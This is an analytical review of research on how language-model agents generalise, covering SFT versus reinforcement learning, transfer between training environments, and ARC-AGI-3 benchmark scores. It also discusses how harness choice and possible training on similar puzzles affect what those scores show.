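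Varied instructions did not prepare the model for harder problems, so the researchers also trained it on worked solutions that spelled out each reasoning step. This helped with larger grids and more boxes in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and with card problems that used five cards or numbers outside the training range. Supervised fine-tuning with both varied instructions and worked solutions matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

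Two papers also look for the explanation in the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has had the advantage in models that handle images, and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough data from a suitable source. It also cites conflicting results on models trained on mathematics and tested on other kinds of reasoning. Huan and colleagues found SFT less effective there, whereas Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long worked solutions could help, depending on training length, data quality and the original model's ability.

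Chu and colleagues' scores remain valid for SFT with a fixed rule, but they do not show that SFT must memorise, because changing the data while keeping the method changed the outcome. In the terms used for game-playing agents, varying a factor in training can produce generalisation that would otherwise depend on the learner's inductive bias.

### From one environment to another

Other researchers have trained agents in one environment and tested them in environments that differ by more than a changed rule. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning in a single environment usually did better than the original model in other environments, even ones that required different knowledge and actions. They still did much worse there than in environments where they had trained, and in some cases the training lowered their scores. The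 amount of transfer depended heavily on the target environment. The researchers attribute one instance of transfer, between a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a question-answering task (SearchQA), to the fact that both involve searching.

The training environment closest in subject to a new domain is not always the best preparation for it. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, compared properties of training environments with how well agents then did in other domains. Success correlated strongly with how much information the agent has to process in each state and how much planning the task demands. Realism mattered less. Agents trained on Sokoban did better in SciWorld, a text environment about science experiments, than agents trained in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks and is more realistic.

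Correlations across a set of environments cannot establish a cause, because environments differ in many ways at once. The researchers therefore also added information to the states of an environment without changing its task, and this alone made agents more robust in other domains. The added information may have taught agents to pick out what was relevant, much as varied backgrounds teach a game-playing agent to ignore scenery. The distance between these environments depends on which skills they share, and nobody can measure that overlap the way they can measure a difference in friction.

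Pretraining affects transfer too. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning environments and the research on them, finds strong transfer in mathematics, programming and science, which it attributes to the large share of pretraining text on these subjects. Training on abstract logic puzzles, which are rarer in that text, brought little benefit in other domains. The study also warns that training on harder problems can severely reduce performance on simpler problems of a similar kind, such as the short programming exercises in HumanEval. An agent may therefore get worse in contexts that look easier than the ones it trained in.

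### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how agents cope with unfamiliar environments. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The news site EconoTimes still gave both scores on 28 October.

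The scores differ because of the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and long conversations are condensed using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Astra's scores also varied with its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before it acts:

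| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gaps between the columns are evidence for the value of memory rather than of progress over time, since each row describes the same model at the same setting. An agent in an unknown game must learn the rules by seeing what its actions do, and if it loses its reasoning after each move, it has to work out some of the rules again.

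OpenAI had already made this argument about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores as 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. That is nearly a fivefold increase, not the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

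François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. According to The Decoder, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-designed harness and scored 97.1% on a known environment but 0% on an unfamiliar one. This supports Chollet's distinction, because the designers' knowledge of the first game did not help in the second.

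Astra was also efficient. On 96% of levels, with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize observed it writing a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, which it used to plan its moves. It did this, as an adaptive policy should, without any training in the test games.

### Why a high score does not break the limit

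The no-free-lunch theorems concern agents that may face any possible environment. One such environment is a game with four buttons, where a randomly chosen button wins a point each turn. Nothing an agent has seen can help it predict the winning button, so every agent wins a quarter of the points on average. An agent that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would do no better at this game than one that pressed buttons at random.

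ARC-AGI-3 contains no games like that. Its rules are deterministic, its goals are fixed, and ARC Prize set the difficulty by testing the games on people. It also limits the games to what it calls core knowledge, the basic ideas it expects any player to have. The games therefore have regularities that people can discover, and the text used to pretrain language models contains many descriptions of such regularities. A learner can succeed because real problems share structure, as Goldblum and colleagues found for ordinary datasets.

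The rise in scores within six months of March 2026 shows that a language model can explore an unfamiliar game and infer its rules, contrary to some pessimistic predictions. It does not show how far the new games were from the training data, and Kirk and colleagues' second condition concerns that distance. ARC Prize says that the benchmark is tightly bounded, does not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and does not show that Astra has general intelligence.

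### How new is a new game?

A researcher can list the 200 training seeds of a Procgen agent, but only the developer of a commercial language model could list its training contexts, so nobody else can measure the model's generalisation gap or check which factors varied in training.

Models with the same score can then differ greatly in how well they handle unfamiliar games. Suppose half of the test games closely resemble games that one model has practised, and it solves 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Its score is 50%. A second model has practised nothing similar and solves half of the games of each kind, so it also scores 50%. On a benchmark made entirely of unfamiliar games, the first model would score 10% and the second 50%. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still train it on other games of the same type.

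ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 to better reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public and did not explain the improvement. The Decoder considers it plausible that training on similar puzzles contributed. Such training could have helped even if it did not include the test games.

Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, offers some independent evidence. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used. The pattern would also fit a model that is good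 at interpolation and weaker at new combinations.

Experiments with smaller models avoid only part of this difficulty. Chu and colleagues knew exactly which rule they had used in their own training, but the model scored 80.8% before that training began, which shows that it had already partly learned the supposedly new rule.
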